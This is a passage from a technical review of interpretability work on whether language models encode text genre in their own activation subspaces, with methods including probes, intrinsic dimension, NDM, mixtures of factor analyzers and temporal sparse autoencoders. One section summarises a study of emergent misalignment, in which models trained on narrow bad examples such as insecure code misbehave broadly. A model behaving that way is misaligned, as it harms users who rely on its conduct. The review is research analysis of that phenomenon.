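If 15% of human-supplied labels are wrong at random, a probe that identifies every genre correctly will score only 85%. This limit doesn't apply when the label records where a text came from. A fine-tuned DeBERTa model matched the source's genre on 89% of passages, compared with 81% for the annotators' majority vote. The model learned from labelled examples, while the annotators worked only from written descriptions of the genres, but it may also have picked up traces of the sources that people overlook. A score above human agreement therefore doesn't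 necessarily mean that a probe identifies genre better than people do. The 0.98 in Mistral 7B measures how well the probe reproduced GPT-4's labels on reviewed chunks.

Poor agreement between annotators also limits how well researchers can match news and stories by topic. If annotators often disagree about which of 100 topics a passage belongs to, news and stories with the same label may still differ in subject.

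### An offset is enough

Even a fully controlled probe would support only the weakest of the three genre claims, that genre can be read linearly. A linear classifier for k genres gives genre c the score w_c·h + b_c, where h is the activation, and picks the genre with the highest score. Only the differences between scores matter, so the classifier depends on at most k − 1 directions. In Mistral 7B's 4,096-dimensional activation space, that is at most four directions for the five synthetic categories and seven for the eight CORE classes. Changes to the activation orthogonal to those directions don't affect the prediction. Along those directions, the genres might differ only by a fixed offset, as in case B, where both genres vary in the same plane.

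Averaging activations over tokens makes an offset even easier to find but makes genre-specific variation harder to find. Suppose activations on stories have an offset of 1 along one direction and vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1 along another, where activations on news don't vary. If the tokens were independent, averaging 100 of them would leave the offset at 1 but shrink the standard deviation to 0.1. Tokens in a real text are correlated, so the standard deviation would shrink less. To find out whether activations on stories vary along directions where activations on news don't, researchers need to measure how they vary from token to token before averaging.

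## Dimensions and subspaces of single texts and genres

Measuring which dimensions each text uses is one way to look for genre-specific variation. An early, informal attempt found no sign that texts have their own dimensions, but it could have detected only large differences. More recent work finds that a text's local dimension varies with its genre, and that some, but not all, small subspaces recur across subjects.

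### The dimensions that one text needs

The early attempt was by the pseudonymous tailcalled (2024), in *Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. It describes a few days' work on Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions. For each text, the procedure was as follows:

1. Run the text through the model and collect the activations of every token at every layer in one table.
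2. Use singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of the table, in order of size. (This is principal component analysis without subtracting the average.)
3. Keep the n largest directions, and delete everything else from what each layer adds to the residual stream.
4. Measure how probable the original text is under this restricted model.
5. Search for the smallest n at which the text is as probable as it was under the unrestricted model. Those n directions span the text's subspace.

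One text began "I believe the meaning of life is", and the model continued it with several sentences about being happy. This text needed 1,886 dimensions, or 46% of the total.

That number depends partly on the length of the text. The passage has about 70 tokens, so the 32 layers produce about 2,300 activations, which span at most 2,300 dimensions. Keeping all of those dimensions should leave the model's computation on this text almost unchanged, so the search was bound to end at or below roughly 2,300. Its result, 1,886, is 82% of that limit. A longer text might well have needed more dimensions.

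The subspace did contain something specific to the text. Without a prompt, the unrestricted model mostly wrote mathematics exercises. When tailcalled restricted it to the subspace of the "meaning of life" text, it wrote broken sentences about being happy. But tailcalled doesn't report what the model wrote when restricted to a random subspace of the same size, or to another text's subspace. The original text also repeats "to be happy" several times, so its largest directions may reflect those words more than the subject.

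### Overlaps between four texts

tailcalled then compared the subspaces of four texts: the one about the meaning of life, an explanation of relativity, a message congratulating a team on a launch, and a list of English words with French translations. Two random subspaces share, on average, the product of their dimensions divided by 4,096. The overlap between each pair of texts matched this chance value to within about 1%. The author had expected all four texts to share some dimensions for language in general, and each to have some of its own for its subject.

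Despite the close match, the test was not sensitive enough to rule out either. Suppose two texts use 2,000 dimensions each. By chance they would share 2,000²/4,096, or about 977. If 20 of each text's dimensions are never used by the other, and the rest of each subspace is random, the random parts have 1,980 dimensions each and lie in the remaining 4,056. They then share 1,980²/4,056, or about 967. That is only 1% less overlap, a difference about the size of the measurement error.

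Each private dimension lowers the expected overlap by half a dimension. The overlap would fall by 5% with 100 private dimensions per text, which the test could have detected, but by only 0.2% with four. The post leaves unclear whether the 1% error is a share of the overlap or of all 4,096 dimensions. In the second case, the error is about 41 dimensions, and each text would need about 80 private dimensions to lower the overlap by that much.

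Shared dimensions make private ones even harder to detect because they raise the overlap. Suppose the two texts have 20 private dimensions each and 40 in common, perhaps for English grammar. The other 1,940 dimensions of each subspace lie at random in the remaining 4,016. The expected overlap is then 40 + 1,940²/4,016, which is again about 977. Both kinds of structure that the author looked for could be present in these amounts without noticeably changing the total overlap.

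A count of shared dimensions also weights all 2,000 of a text's directions equally, from the strongest to the weakest. If news and stories differed in ten directions that carried a fifth of their variance, the count would hardly change, but the score from the earlier test for a genre subspace would change a great deal because it compares shares of variance. With only one text of each kind, even a clear departure from chance could have come from topic, length or layout instead of genre.

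### Directions that half the texts use

To look for rarely used dimensions, tailcalled had the model generate 1,291 texts without prompts, combined their subspaces, and scored each direction by how many texts used it. The scores ranged from about 625 to about the maximum of 1,291. Because about half of the texts used even the least-used direction, tailcalled concluded that the model has no dimensions specific to one domain. However, tailcalled argued that some directions must still be "domain-biased", because otherwise researchers could not steer models by adding vectors.

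A direction that most texts don't use could still score about 625. The score adds up, over all the texts, the share of the direction's squared length that lies inside each text's subspace. A score of 625 could therefore mean that half of the subspaces contain the direction completely, or that every subspace contains about half of its squared length. Chance alone produces the second pattern when subspaces are this large, since a random 2,000-dimensional subspace contains on average 49% of the squared length of any direction.

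The range of scores shows that the subspaces are not random, despite the title of the post. For 1,291 random subspaces, all the scores would lie within about 36 of their average. The actual scores covered a range of more than 600, so some directions appeared in nearly every text while others were much less common. We would expect this if a few strong directions dominate the activations on every text. The range doesn't show whether texts of the same genre share the less common directions.

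Most of the 1,291 texts were mathematics problems, which made them a poor sample for studying genre. The author also notes that pooling all the layers could hide structure, because a direction may have different meanings at different depths. Two further weaknesses the author names are that the method ranks directions by size, although small ones may matter more for predictions, and that it treats each direction as either used or unused. The author suggests that the null result might come from superposition, from pooling the layers, or from general-purpose methods that the model applies to every text, but a lack of statistical power would explain it equally well.

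### Intrinsic dimension by genre

Activations on a text could spread over hundreds of dimensions and still vary in only a few independent ways around any one point. This local number is the intrinsic dimension, and Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts*, found that it differs between genres. For each text, they treated the last-layer activations of its tokens as a cloud of points, and estimated the dimension of the cloud with a method called persistent homology dimension:

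1. Draw n of the points at random.
2. Join them all into one network of straight links with the smallest possible total length (a minimum spanning tree).
3. Find out how fast the total length grows as n increases. If it grows in proportion to nˢ, the dimension is 1/(1 − s).

For points along a line, adding more points divides the same length into smaller pieces, so s is 0 and the dimension is 1. For points spread over a square, quadrupling the number of points halves the typical gap between them. There are then four times as many links, each half as long, so the total length doubles. This means s is 1/2 and the dimension is 2.

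At higher dimensions, the estimate depends on small differences in how fast the total length grows. Doubling the number of points multiplies the total length by 1.83 if the dimension is 8 and by 1.87 if it is 10.5. Estimates for short texts are therefore noisy, and Pedashenko and colleagues left out texts of fewer than 150 tokens.

The texts came from a collection made for detecting machine-written text, and 172,750 remained after filtering. Most of the analysis of meaning and style used human-written texts. The activations came from three small models: Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and RoBERTa-base. The means below are for Gemma.

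| Group | Typical sources | Mean intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific and technical | Research papers, medical texts | 7.5–8 |
| Factual | News reports, Wikipedia | 8–9 |
| Opinion and creative | Essays, forum posts, short fiction | 9–10.5 |

Among the public collections, biomedical papers had the lowest values and short fiction the highest. The order of the sources was nearly the same in all three models, so it is unlikely to result from the geometry of just one. These are differences in averages, though, and many stories probably have a lower dimension than many research papers. Most well-formed texts had values between 5 and 15.

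Pedashenko and colleagues formed the three groups after measuring the dimensions, so the groups were certain to have different means. The evidence that genre affects dimension is that sources with similar values also seem to be similar kinds of text. One exception is a set of Wikipedia articles on computer science, which fell into the scientific group, while Wikipedia articles in general fell into the factual group. This suggests that topic matters too, and the study didn't match texts from different genres by topic.

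### Vocabulary, repetition and spelling

Much of the difference between genres may come from how often texts repeat words. In Gemma, intrinsic dimension correlated with the variety of vocabulary within a moving window of text (0.47) and with the repetition of content words between neighbouring sentences (−0.40). Syntactic variety and complexity made little difference.

Pedashenko and colleagues offer a possible mechanism. A token's activation is on average closer to its nearest neighbour when that neighbour is another occurrence of the same token. A paper that uses "protein" in every sentence therefore contains many tight clusters, which shorten the links in the network and may slow the growth of its total length. They also built a linear model that predicted a text's dimension from its vocabulary and the activity of several SAE features related to style. Its predictions correlated with the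 measured values at 0.68, and two measures of vocabulary variety were more important than any SAE feature.

Another of their tests held content roughly constant by using a corpus of 189 texts, each in versions for elementary, intermediate and advanced readers of English. The mean dimension rose from 9.5 for the elementary versions to 12.5 for the advanced ones, a difference as large as that between biomedical papers and short fiction. The paper describes these texts as stories and concludes that genre matters more than difficulty, because even the elementary versions scored higher than scientific writing. But the texts are newspaper articles that teachers adapted for learners. If they are counted as news, simplified news scored higher than ordinary news and advanced news scored higher than fiction, which is evidence against each genre having a stable dimension.

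Changes to spelling had effects of a similar size. Pedashenko and colleagues altered the texts in three ways and measured the median dimension again:

| Text | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.69 | 8.11 |
| Random letters replaced by lookalikes | 9.47 | 9.83 |
| The same, but with each word always altered in the same way | 8.90 | 8.87 |
| Inner letters of each word shuffled, always in the same way | 11.17 | 10.25 |

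In both models, lookalike letters had less effect when repeated words still matched, which supports the repetition explanation. But shuffling the inner letters also preserves repetition, and in Gemma it raised the dimension by 2.5, nearly the difference between science and fiction. In RoBERTa, shuffling made almost no difference, and lookalike letters lowered the dimension. A higher dimension therefore doesn't necessarily mean a richer plot or more emotion, as the paper suggests for fiction. Comparing news and stories with equally varied vocabulary would show whether genre has any effect beyond that of vocabulary.

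The paper's steering experiments don't establish that SAE features change intrinsic dimension. Pedashenko and colleagues took features whose activity correlated with intrinsic dimension and added multiples of their decoder vectors to Gemma's activations while it wrote. In a passage about an old Ford that would not start, steering with a feature associated with low dimension made the model write as if it were introducing a research paper. With a feature associated with high dimension, the model introduced John, a veteran restorer who had replaced the pump and the fuel lines. The features clearly change the kind of text. The paper also describes their effect on dimension as causal, but it illustrates the experiments with excerpts and reports no measurement of dimension after steering.

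### A different dimension is not a different subspace

Even a reliable difference in intrinsic dimension would not show that genres have their own subspaces. In the earlier cases A and B, each genre has an intrinsic dimension of 2, but the two genres' planes are perpendicular in case A and identical in case B.

Two genres can also differ in dimension without occupying separate subspaces. For example, research papers might vary along a line, which has dimension 1, and stories throughout a plane containing that line, which has dimension 2. The ranking from science to fiction is equally consistent with research papers using a subset of fiction's directions and with the two genres using completely separate directions.

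### Ten, sixty and nineteen hundred

Pedashenko and colleagues give a local dimension of about 10 and a global dimension of about 60, while tailcalled's text needed about 1,900 dimensions. These numbers measure different things, so they don't contradict each other.

A curved shape can have a low local dimension and still extend through many dimensions of space. The months of the year, for example, form a circle with ripples from faster waves. Each wave needs a sine and a cosine, so a curve made from 30 waves can span 60 dimensions. Its local dimension is still 1, because a point on the curve can only move forwards or backwards.

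The estimate of 60 is indirect. For each text, Pedashenko and colleagues calculated the share of variance in the top k principal components, then measured how this share correlated with intrinsic dimension across texts. The correlation was strongest when k was about 60. They took this as a sign that activations on a text extend through roughly 60 dimensions, or 60 to 100 in another passage. But the peak shows only that the share of variance in the top 60 or so components is the one most closely related to intrinsic dimension. A text could need more or fewer components to account for most of its variance.

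The figure of 1,900 is much larger because it is based on predictions instead of variance. A direction with 0.01% of the variance barely affects the other two measures, but deleting it can change the model's output if a later layer uses it. tailcalled also required no loss of probability and deleted the unwanted directions at all 32 layers, so small errors could build up. The two smaller figures come from the last layer only, and from different models.

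Model width explains little of the gap. Across six Qwen3 models, the median intrinsic dimension rose only from 9.4 to 10.4 as width grew from 1,024 to 5,120. If most of the variation on a text takes up tens of dimensions, the part specific to a genre could easily take up fewer than the 20 to 80 private dimensions that tailcalled's test needed.

### The same contrast in four subjects

Overlap is easier to detect when the subspaces are much smaller than the full space. Two random 2,000-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space overlap by 49% on average, so identical ones overlap only about twice as much. Two identical 4-dimensional subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional space overlap 1,280 times as much as random ones.

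Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, measured subspaces of this size in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open chat model from Alibaba. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of some models to behave badly on unrelated questions after training on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code. Nadaf looked for an explanation in how the model represents the speaker, and extracted the subspaces before any such training:

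1. Have the model answer a question under a neutral instruction, and keep the answer.
2. Feed that answer back to the model twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious.
3. At each of 24 middle layers, average the activations over the answer's tokens and subtract one average from the other. The words of the answer are identical, so the difference comes from the prompts.
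4. Repeat this for 12 questions on one subject, and find the four directions that best account for the 288 differences.

Nadaf did this separately for medicine, finance, sports and code. For each subject, Nadaf used the contrast between reckless and cautious speakers to find a "persona" subspace, and other pairs of prompts to find a style subspace (formal or casual, terse or florid) and a topic subspace (different framings of the subject). The first three rows of the table compare the same contrast across subjects, averaged over the six pairs of subjects. For the last two rows, Nadaf combined the four subjects into one 8-dimensional subspace for each contrast.

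| Comparison | Mean squared cosine | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Persona, between subjects | 0.513 | 0.0008 |
| Style, between subjects | 0.801 | 0.0008 |
| Topic, between subjects | 0.455 | 0.0008 |
| Persona against style | 0.182 | 0.0016 |
| Persona against topic | 0.097 | 0.0016 |

All five overlaps are far above chance, but random subspaces are a weak comparison because activations vary much more along some directions than others. Comparing persona with style is more informative. If every change of prompt moved activations along the same few strong directions, the persona and style subspaces should overlap about as much as persona subspaces from different subjects do. They overlap much less, sharing the equivalent of about 1.5 of their eight dimensions, so the large overlaps between subjects are at least partly specific to each contrast.

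Nadaf also tested this by shuffling the persona and style labels among the eight subspaces and rebuilding the combined subspaces. The real labels gave less overlap than the shuffled ones. However, four subjects allow only 70 ways to assign the labels, and only 35 of these are distinct because swapping the two labels throughout doesn't change the overlap, which is too few for strong evidence.

Nadaf points out that formal and casual writing differ in much the same way in medicine as in code, so the style directions should be similar in both. The high overlap for style therefore doesn't mean that style is more important to the model than persona. The lower overlap for topic may partly reflect the method, because topic differences spread over more directions than style differences did, and a four-dimensional subspace could miss more of them.

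Nadaf's results show that a change in style has much the same effect on activations whatever the subject. If genre behaves like style, one set of directions might distinguish news from stories, whether the text is about medicine, sports or anything else, and a genre probe could work on topics absent from its training data. But these directions do not define subspaces for medical or financial text, because Nadaf did not compare how activations vary across medical answers with how they vary across answers about code. Each direction also comes from a difference between two averages, so it describes an offset rather than a dimension of variation.

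### Different relations in five domains

In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) found much less overlap between subspaces for different relations. They gave Llama 3 8B short descriptions from five domains: the order of variables by size, the positions of objects, family trees, metro maps, and people who help or follow one another. A typical description of positions was "The ball is left of the plane. The ball is below the shirt."

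Each domain has its own trained probe, a linear map from activations to a smaller space. In that space, related items should lie close together, and the direction from one item to another should correspond to how they are related. In the example, the direction from the ball to the plane should correspond to "left of", and that from the ball to the shirt to "below". The probes recovered much of this structure from the middle layers, but almost none from a model with random weights.

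Diego-Simón and colleagues compared domains by converting each relation's direction back into the model's activation space and measuring the mean squared cosine between the resulting subspaces. They describe the domains as largely disjoint, and the only clear overlap was between the positions of objects and the order of variables. "Right of" and "greater than" both place items in a sequence, so the model may use some of the same directions for both.

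They show the overlaps as a heat map but don't give a chance level. For two domains with two relations each, chance would be 2/4,096, or about 0.0005. An overlap of 0.05 would look negligible on a scale from 0 to 1, but it would be about 100 times chance. "Largely disjoint" therefore means that the overlaps are small, and they could still be well above chance. Even overlaps at chance would not show that training had separated the domains.

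Two aspects of the method could also make the domains look more separate than they are. First, each domain had its own vocabulary, with letters for variables, first names for relatives and landmarks for metro stops. When Diego-Simón and colleagues tested the probes on names not seen in training, accuracy fell substantially, so the probes depended partly on the specific words. Second, even probes trained on two halves of one domain might not find the same directions. The method found overlap between positions and order, so it can detect shared directions, but this result doesn't show how many it misses.

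### What the overlaps depend on

The two studies gave different results mainly because their questions differed. Nadaf applied one contrast to several subjects and found similar directions. Diego-Simón and colleagues looked for a different set of relations in each domain and mostly found different directions, except where the relations were alike. Subspaces seem to overlap when they encode the same kind of information, even if the subject changes.

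Feucht and colleagues found subspaces for the same quantity in different calendar and arithmetic tasks, and these subspaces fit this pattern. The overlap between the answer subspaces rose well above chance at around layers 16 to 20, close to the layer where the model does the important part of the calculation. They averaged the cosines without squaring them, which gives about 0.05 for random subspaces instead of 0.004, so their values need to be converted before they can be compared with Nadaf's.

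Nadaf's method would also work for genre. A researcher could take passages that might appear in either a news report or a short story and run the model on each one twice, once after a note saying it comes from a news report and once after a note saying it comes from a short story. Subtracting the average activations for one genre from those for the other would give an offset for genre with no difference in the passages' wording. Repeating this for several subjects would show whether the offset is the same in each. The researcher could also fit a subspace to the variation among individual token activations under each note. If activations varied along certain dimensions only when the note presented the passage as fiction, neither the passage's vocabulary nor its topic could explain the difference.

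## Unsupervised decompositions into subspaces and regions

Nadaf chose a contrast, and Diego-Simón and colleagues chose a set of relations, before looking for the matching subspaces. Unsupervised methods find subspaces from activations alone, and the researcher then works out what each one encodes. Neighbor distance minimization (NDM) splits activation space into one set of perpendicular subspaces that applies to every text. A mixture of factor analyzers (MFA) divides the space into thousands of regions, each with its own subspace. Some recent sparse autoencoders separate what stays constant over a passage from what changes with each token. No published study seems to have used any of these methods to test for genre subspaces, but their code is public and such tests would need fairly few resources.

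### Neighbor distance minimization

If mutually exclusive features share dimensions, as Huang and Hahn argue, activation space should split into perpendicular subspaces that each hold one group of such features. NDM searches for these subspaces as follows:

1. Rotate all the activations with a matrix R.
2. Cut the rotated coordinates into blocks, for example 1 to 32, 33 to 64 and so on. Each block is a subspace perpendicular to the others.
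3. For each activation and each block, find the other activation with the closest coordinates in that block.
4. Adjust R to make these distances smaller on average, and repeat.
5. At intervals, estimate how much information each pair of blocks shares, divided by the pair's total number of dimensions. Merge pairs above a threshold, and stop when none remain.

Suppose three features lie in the xy plane and two more lie along the z axis, with at most one from each group active at a time. If we split the space into xy and z, the points projected onto the xy plane fall on three lines, where each has close neighbours. If we split it into xz and y, the points projected onto the xz plane scatter across it, because features from the two groups combine at any strengths, so their neighbours are further away.

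A more general explanation uses entropy, which measures how spread out the data are. Shorter distances within a block mean lower entropy. The sum of the blocks' entropies is at least the entropy of the whole space, and equals it only if the blocks are independent. Rotation can't change the entropy of the whole space, so lowering the sum brings the blocks closer to independence. NDM only approximately minimises this sum, because it minimises the distance itself, while entropy depends on the logarithm of the distance.

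In the toy network with 40 features in 12 dimensions, NDM recovered two six-dimensional blocks, each containing one group of 20 features. With 400 features in four groups and 64 dimensions, the blocks came close to the true groups, but training sometimes got stuck. Huang and Hahn ran these tests on toy networks whose groups were already clearly perpendicular, so the tests show that NDM can find such structure, but not what it returns when the structure is absent. Any rotation produces perpendicular blocks, so evidence that a language model arranges its features this way has to come from what the blocks do, not from their being perpendicular.

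### What the blocks do in language models

Earlier researchers had worked out how GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, completes a few kinds of sentence. For example, it should continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Huang and Hahn replaced the contents of one block at a time with those from the same sentence with 1701 as the starting year. If a single block holds the starting year, only replacing that block should matter. At layer 9, replacing one of the 13 blocks lowered the probability of a valid year by 30 percentage points. Replacing the next most influential block lowered it by 5 points, and replacing any other lowered it by less than 2.

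They summarised five such tests with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. It is 0 if every block has the same effect and close to 1 if only one block has any effect.

| How the space is cut into blocks | Average Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| NDM | 0.71 |
| Clusters of SAE features | 0.56 |
| Principal components, in two different orders | 0.38 and 0.32 |
| Random rotation | 0.21 |
| Original coordinates | 0.21 |

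Principal components are the most useful comparison because they are already uncorrelated. They still score lower than NDM, so removing correlations between blocks is not enough to match it. NDM's score of 0.71 is somewhat optimistic because it is the best of 24 settings on the same five tests, but 22 of the 24 beat the SAE clusters' 0.56. The SAE clusters concentrated the unadjusted effect more strongly than NDM in two of the five tests.

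Huang and Hahn also tested Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 2 2B on prompts that contradict what the model has learned, such as a passage stating that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature. The model can complete "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in" from the passage or from memory. In Qwen, a 256-dimensional block affected only answers from memory, and a 64-dimensional block affected only answers from the passage. Huang and Hahn caution that nobody knows the full mechanism in these models, so the blocks may carry information that supports the two kinds of answer rather than the answers themselves.

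With the best settings, NDM scored 0.71 when trained on activations from MiniPile and 0.61 when trained on activations from OpenWebText. Huang and Hahn suspect that MiniPile's greater diversity explains the difference. If so, the blocks partly reflect the mix of texts, and a rotation learned from news alone might differ from one learned from a broader collection.

### A block for context

To interpret a block, Huang and Hahn took an activation's contents in that block, searched more than a million other activations for contents pointing in a similar direction, and looked for what the texts had in common. They described the 11 blocks at layer 4 of GPT-2 Small as follows:

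| What the block mostly encodes | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| The last few tokens (five blocks) | 512 |
| Whether a token repeats an earlier one | 64 |
| The previous token | 64 |
| Position in the text | 32 |
| Longer context, such as the topic | 32 |
| Unclear (two blocks) | 64 |

Layer 9 also had a 64-dimensional block for longer context. These blocks are the best candidates for encoding genre. At layer 4, one activation's closest matches came from texts about software licences, and another's came from technical descriptions of medical or physical processes. A third activation's closest matches were online advertisements and announcements urging readers to do something. The advertisements share a purpose, which is part of genre, while the texts about software licences share a topic and a document type. A few examples without genre labels aren't enough to determine which of these the block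 encodes.

NDM could also miss a genre subspace that exists. In case A from the start, genre 1 varies along axes 1 and 2, and genre 2 along axes 3 and 4. Suppose NDM must split this space into two planes, and each genre has 5,000 activations spread evenly over a square with side length 1. If each genre gets its own plane, an activation's nearest neighbour is about 0.007 away in that plane and 0 away in the other, where the whole genre sits at the origin. If one plane contains axes 1 and 3 and the other contains axes 2 and 4, every activation lies on a line in both planes, and its two nearest-neighbour distances add up to about 0.0002. NDM would therefore produce planes that mix the genres. This follows from the argument behind the method, which puts mutually exclusive variation in the same block, because variation in one genre excludes variation in the other. If NDM didn't find separate news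 and story blocks, that would not be evidence against genre subspaces.

NDM is better suited to case B, where a fixed offset along axis 3 marks genre 2. The offset is independent of the variation along axes 1 and 2, so NDM can place it in its own block. The context blocks in GPT-2 may contain such markers.

Huang and Hahn released their code and trained rotations. With these, one could run GPT-2 on news and stories matched by topic, train a genre probe on each block, and test it on unseen newspapers and magazines. If the 32-dimensional context block encodes genre, its probe should do better than probes on other blocks of the same size. To look for genre-specific variation, one could fit a separate subspace to each genre inside every block. In case A, this would recover axis 1 for one genre and axis 3 for the other, even though NDM had put both axes in the same plane.

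### Mixtures of factor analyzers

*From Directions to Regions* drops the assumption that one set of subspaces serves every text. An MFA describes the density of activations as a sum of K overlapping bell-shaped clouds:

p(x) = Σₖ πₖ N(x | μₖ, WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ)

Here N is the multivariate normal density, πₖ is the share of activations in region k, and μₖ is the region's centre. The columns of Wₖ span the few directions along which activations in the region vary together. All regions share the diagonal matrix Ψ, which describes the remaining noise. Training adjusts πₖ, μₖ, Wₖ and Ψ to make the observed activations as probable as possible.

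To decompose an activation x, the method first computes the probability that it belongs to each region, which is region k's term in the sum divided by the whole sum. Within a region, it then estimates the coordinates of the offset from the centre:

z = (I + WₖᵀΨ⁻¹Wₖ)⁻¹ WₖᵀΨ⁻¹(x − μₖ)

The activation is approximately μₖ + Wₖz. For example, suppose a region in two dimensions has centre (10, 0), varies along W = (0, 2), and has noise of variance 1 in both coordinates. The activation (10.5, 3) differs from the centre by (0.5, 3). The formula gives z = 1.2, so the offset is (0, 2.4) and the reconstruction is (10, 2.4). The method treats the remaining (0.5, 0.6) as noise.

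The researchers trained 12 MFAs on activations from two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, using text from The Pile. Each MFA had about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with ten directions per region. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the token "National", whose directions separated sports leagues from government committees. Others covered a broad theme. In one about films and television, the directions separated fantasy, sitcoms and detective stories. These are genres that the text discusses, so this isn't evidence that the model represents the genre of the text itself.

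Gemma's regions became mostly narrow as their number increased, while Llama's remained mostly broad even with 32,000. Directions within broad regions more often reflected meaning, and those within narrow regions more often reflected grammar or form, such as capital letters and punctuation. GPT-5 mini assigned these labels after a check against human annotators.

A theme often covered several regions. Of 670 regions from the MFAs with 8,000 regions each, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% shared one with all three. For example, happiness and surprise had separate regions within the same neighbourhood of emotions.

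### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

An SAE reconstructs an activation by adding many vectors from one dictionary, while an MFA usually describes it with a centre and an offset. *From Directions to Regions* measured how much of each reconstruction people could interpret, weighting each part by its length. The average was 0.96 for MFAs and 0.29 for SAEs, over 50 activations per method.

This gap probably overstates the difference, because the two methods were judged by different criteria. An SAE feature counted as interpretable if its published description matched the text. An MFA offset counted if annotators saw a concept shared by the activation's neighbours in the region but not by the region's most distant activations. A centre also includes whatever all activations have in common, which can make it long and give it a large weight. The measure also excludes anything the MFA treats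 as noise.

Tests that change the model's answers provide firmer evidence. The RAVEL benchmark tests whether a method can find the part of an activation that encodes one fact about an entity, such as a city's continent. In Gemma, the MFA scored 85.7% on continents and the SAE 71.7%. On a task about which option the model will choose in a multiple-choice question, they scored 80.2% and 64.9%. Using only its centres, the MFA still scored 86% on continents, but its multiple-choice score fell to 39%. So the continent depends mainly on which region an activation is in, while the choice of option depends on variation within the region. The two genre claims differ in a similar way, since genre could change where activations are centred or how they vary around that centre.

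### Fixed blocks and changing regions

| | NDM | MFA |
|---|---|---|
| Subspaces | The same for every text | One for each region |
| What the method imposes | Perpendicular blocks that fill the space | A fixed number of directions in every region |
| Case A: genres vary along different axes | Blocks that mix the genres | Two regions with one centre and different subspaces |
| Case B: only an offset marks genre | A block for the offset | Two regions with different centres and one subspace |

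The MFA column shows an ideal fit with two regions. MFA matches the claim about local structure better than NDM does, because it allows a direction to matter in one region and not in another. But neither method tests whether feature directions are nearly orthogonal. NDM forces its blocks to be orthogonal, and MFA identifies each region's subspace but not particular axes within it, so we can always choose perpendicular ones.

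The main text of *From Directions to Regions* doesn't compare the subspaces of neighbouring regions or test whether regions match text genres. The released MFAs could be used to do both. As with genres, a researcher should compare the overlap between neighbouring regions with the overlap between two fits of the same region to separate halves of the data. This matters most for the MFAs with 32,000 regions, which had about 3,000 activations per region on average.

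Even a clear difference between the directions of neighbouring regions might come from a curve. For example, an MFA might give each month on a circle its own region with one direction, tangent to the circle. Directions for neighbouring months would then be 30° apart, and those for months three apart would be perpendicular, even though the whole circle lies in one plane. Researchers should therefore also count the dimensions that the regions span together.

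Narrow regions offer a good way to test whether genres have different subspaces. A region for the word "in" will contain activations from both news and stories, all with the same current token. One could subtract each genre's average within the region, fit a subspace to each genre, and compare the two on unseen documents. If activations for "in" varied along different directions in news and stories, the current token could not explain the difference. The test would still need matched topics, because the context of "in" differs between "in court" and "in love". Counting how often each genre's tokens fall in each region would test only whether genre affects an activation's location.

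### Separating slow context from token content

Genre usually stays the same throughout a passage, while words and grammar change from token to token. An ordinary SAE doesn't use this difference, because it treats each token separately. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, divided an SAE's 16,000 features into a slow fifth and a remaining four-fifths that can change freely. Training has three aims:

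- The slow features alone should reconstruct each activation as well as they can.
- All the features together should reconstruct it better.
- A token's slow features should resemble those of the previous token more than those of tokens from other passages.

The comparison with other passages is necessary because features that never changed would otherwise satisfy the third aim perfectly.

Bhalla and colleagues trained these SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and the smaller Pythia-160m. They then used probes on tokens from exam questions to predict each token's part of speech, which question it came from, and that question's subject. Probes on the temporal SAE predicted the subject and the question better than probes on ordinary SAEs, with little or no loss for part of speech. The temporal SAE reconstructed activations about as well as the others. Results on Wikipedia and on web pages sorted by domain followed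 the same pattern, but domain labels don't separate genre from topic.

Some slow features have labels that sound like genres, such as "medical case reports", "court case citations" and "patent descriptions". A language model wrote these labels, and each one also implies a topic. An ordinary SAE trained for comparison also had features for patent descriptions and medical research, so finding them does not require training for slowness. Other temporal features, such as "informal personal anecdotes" and "legal and formal language", depend less on topic.

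Even these labels can be misleading. Bhalla and colleagues found that, in a collection of chatbot answers, the feature for legal and formal language was more active in the answers that human raters rejected. But the rejected answers were also longer, averaging 49 tokens instead of 38, and the difference in the feature's activity tracked the difference in length. They also joined unrelated texts and saw some features stay active after the text changed, so a slow feature can reflect an earlier document still in the model's context.

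The choice of neighbouring token affects what the slow features represent. When Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a random one of the preceding 25 or so, instead of the one immediately before it, accuracy in Pythia rose by 11 percentage points for identifying the question and fell by 10 for part of speech. Accuracy for the subject hardly changed. Longer gaps might suit genre, but they would also favour anything else that stays constant over a passage, including its author and topic.

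More recent methods relax the requirement for smoothness between neighbouring tokens. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives each feature its own timescale. It reports that ordinary SAE features persist longer in natural text than in shuffled text, so some slow structure is present without special training. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) trains on the average activation over a span, because features for concepts often appear at scattered positions. For example, a feature for attributed quotation could be typical of news but active on only a few tokens per paragraph. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) argues that temporal SAEs favour surface features because they still have to reconstruct individual tokens, and proposes learning from larger chunks of text.

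All these methods are better at finding a genre offset than a genre subspace. A feature that stays constant throughout a document shifts all of that document's activations by the same amount, and averaging over a span removes most of the variation within the span. If news and stories vary along different dimensions, the difference should appear mainly in the features that change from token to token. Bhalla and colleagues released their trained SAEs, so a researcher could use the slow features to predict genre on unseen topics. They could then reconstruct activations from the remaining features alone and test whether those reconstructions vary along different dimensions in news and stories.

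## Changing activations along directions and subspaces

Probes and fitted subspaces show what information activations contain, but not whether later layers use it. To test that, a researcher has to intervene by changing an activation partway through the model, then run the remaining layers and measure how the output changes. The earlier experiments that steered models along semantic axes or with SAE features were interventions of this kind.

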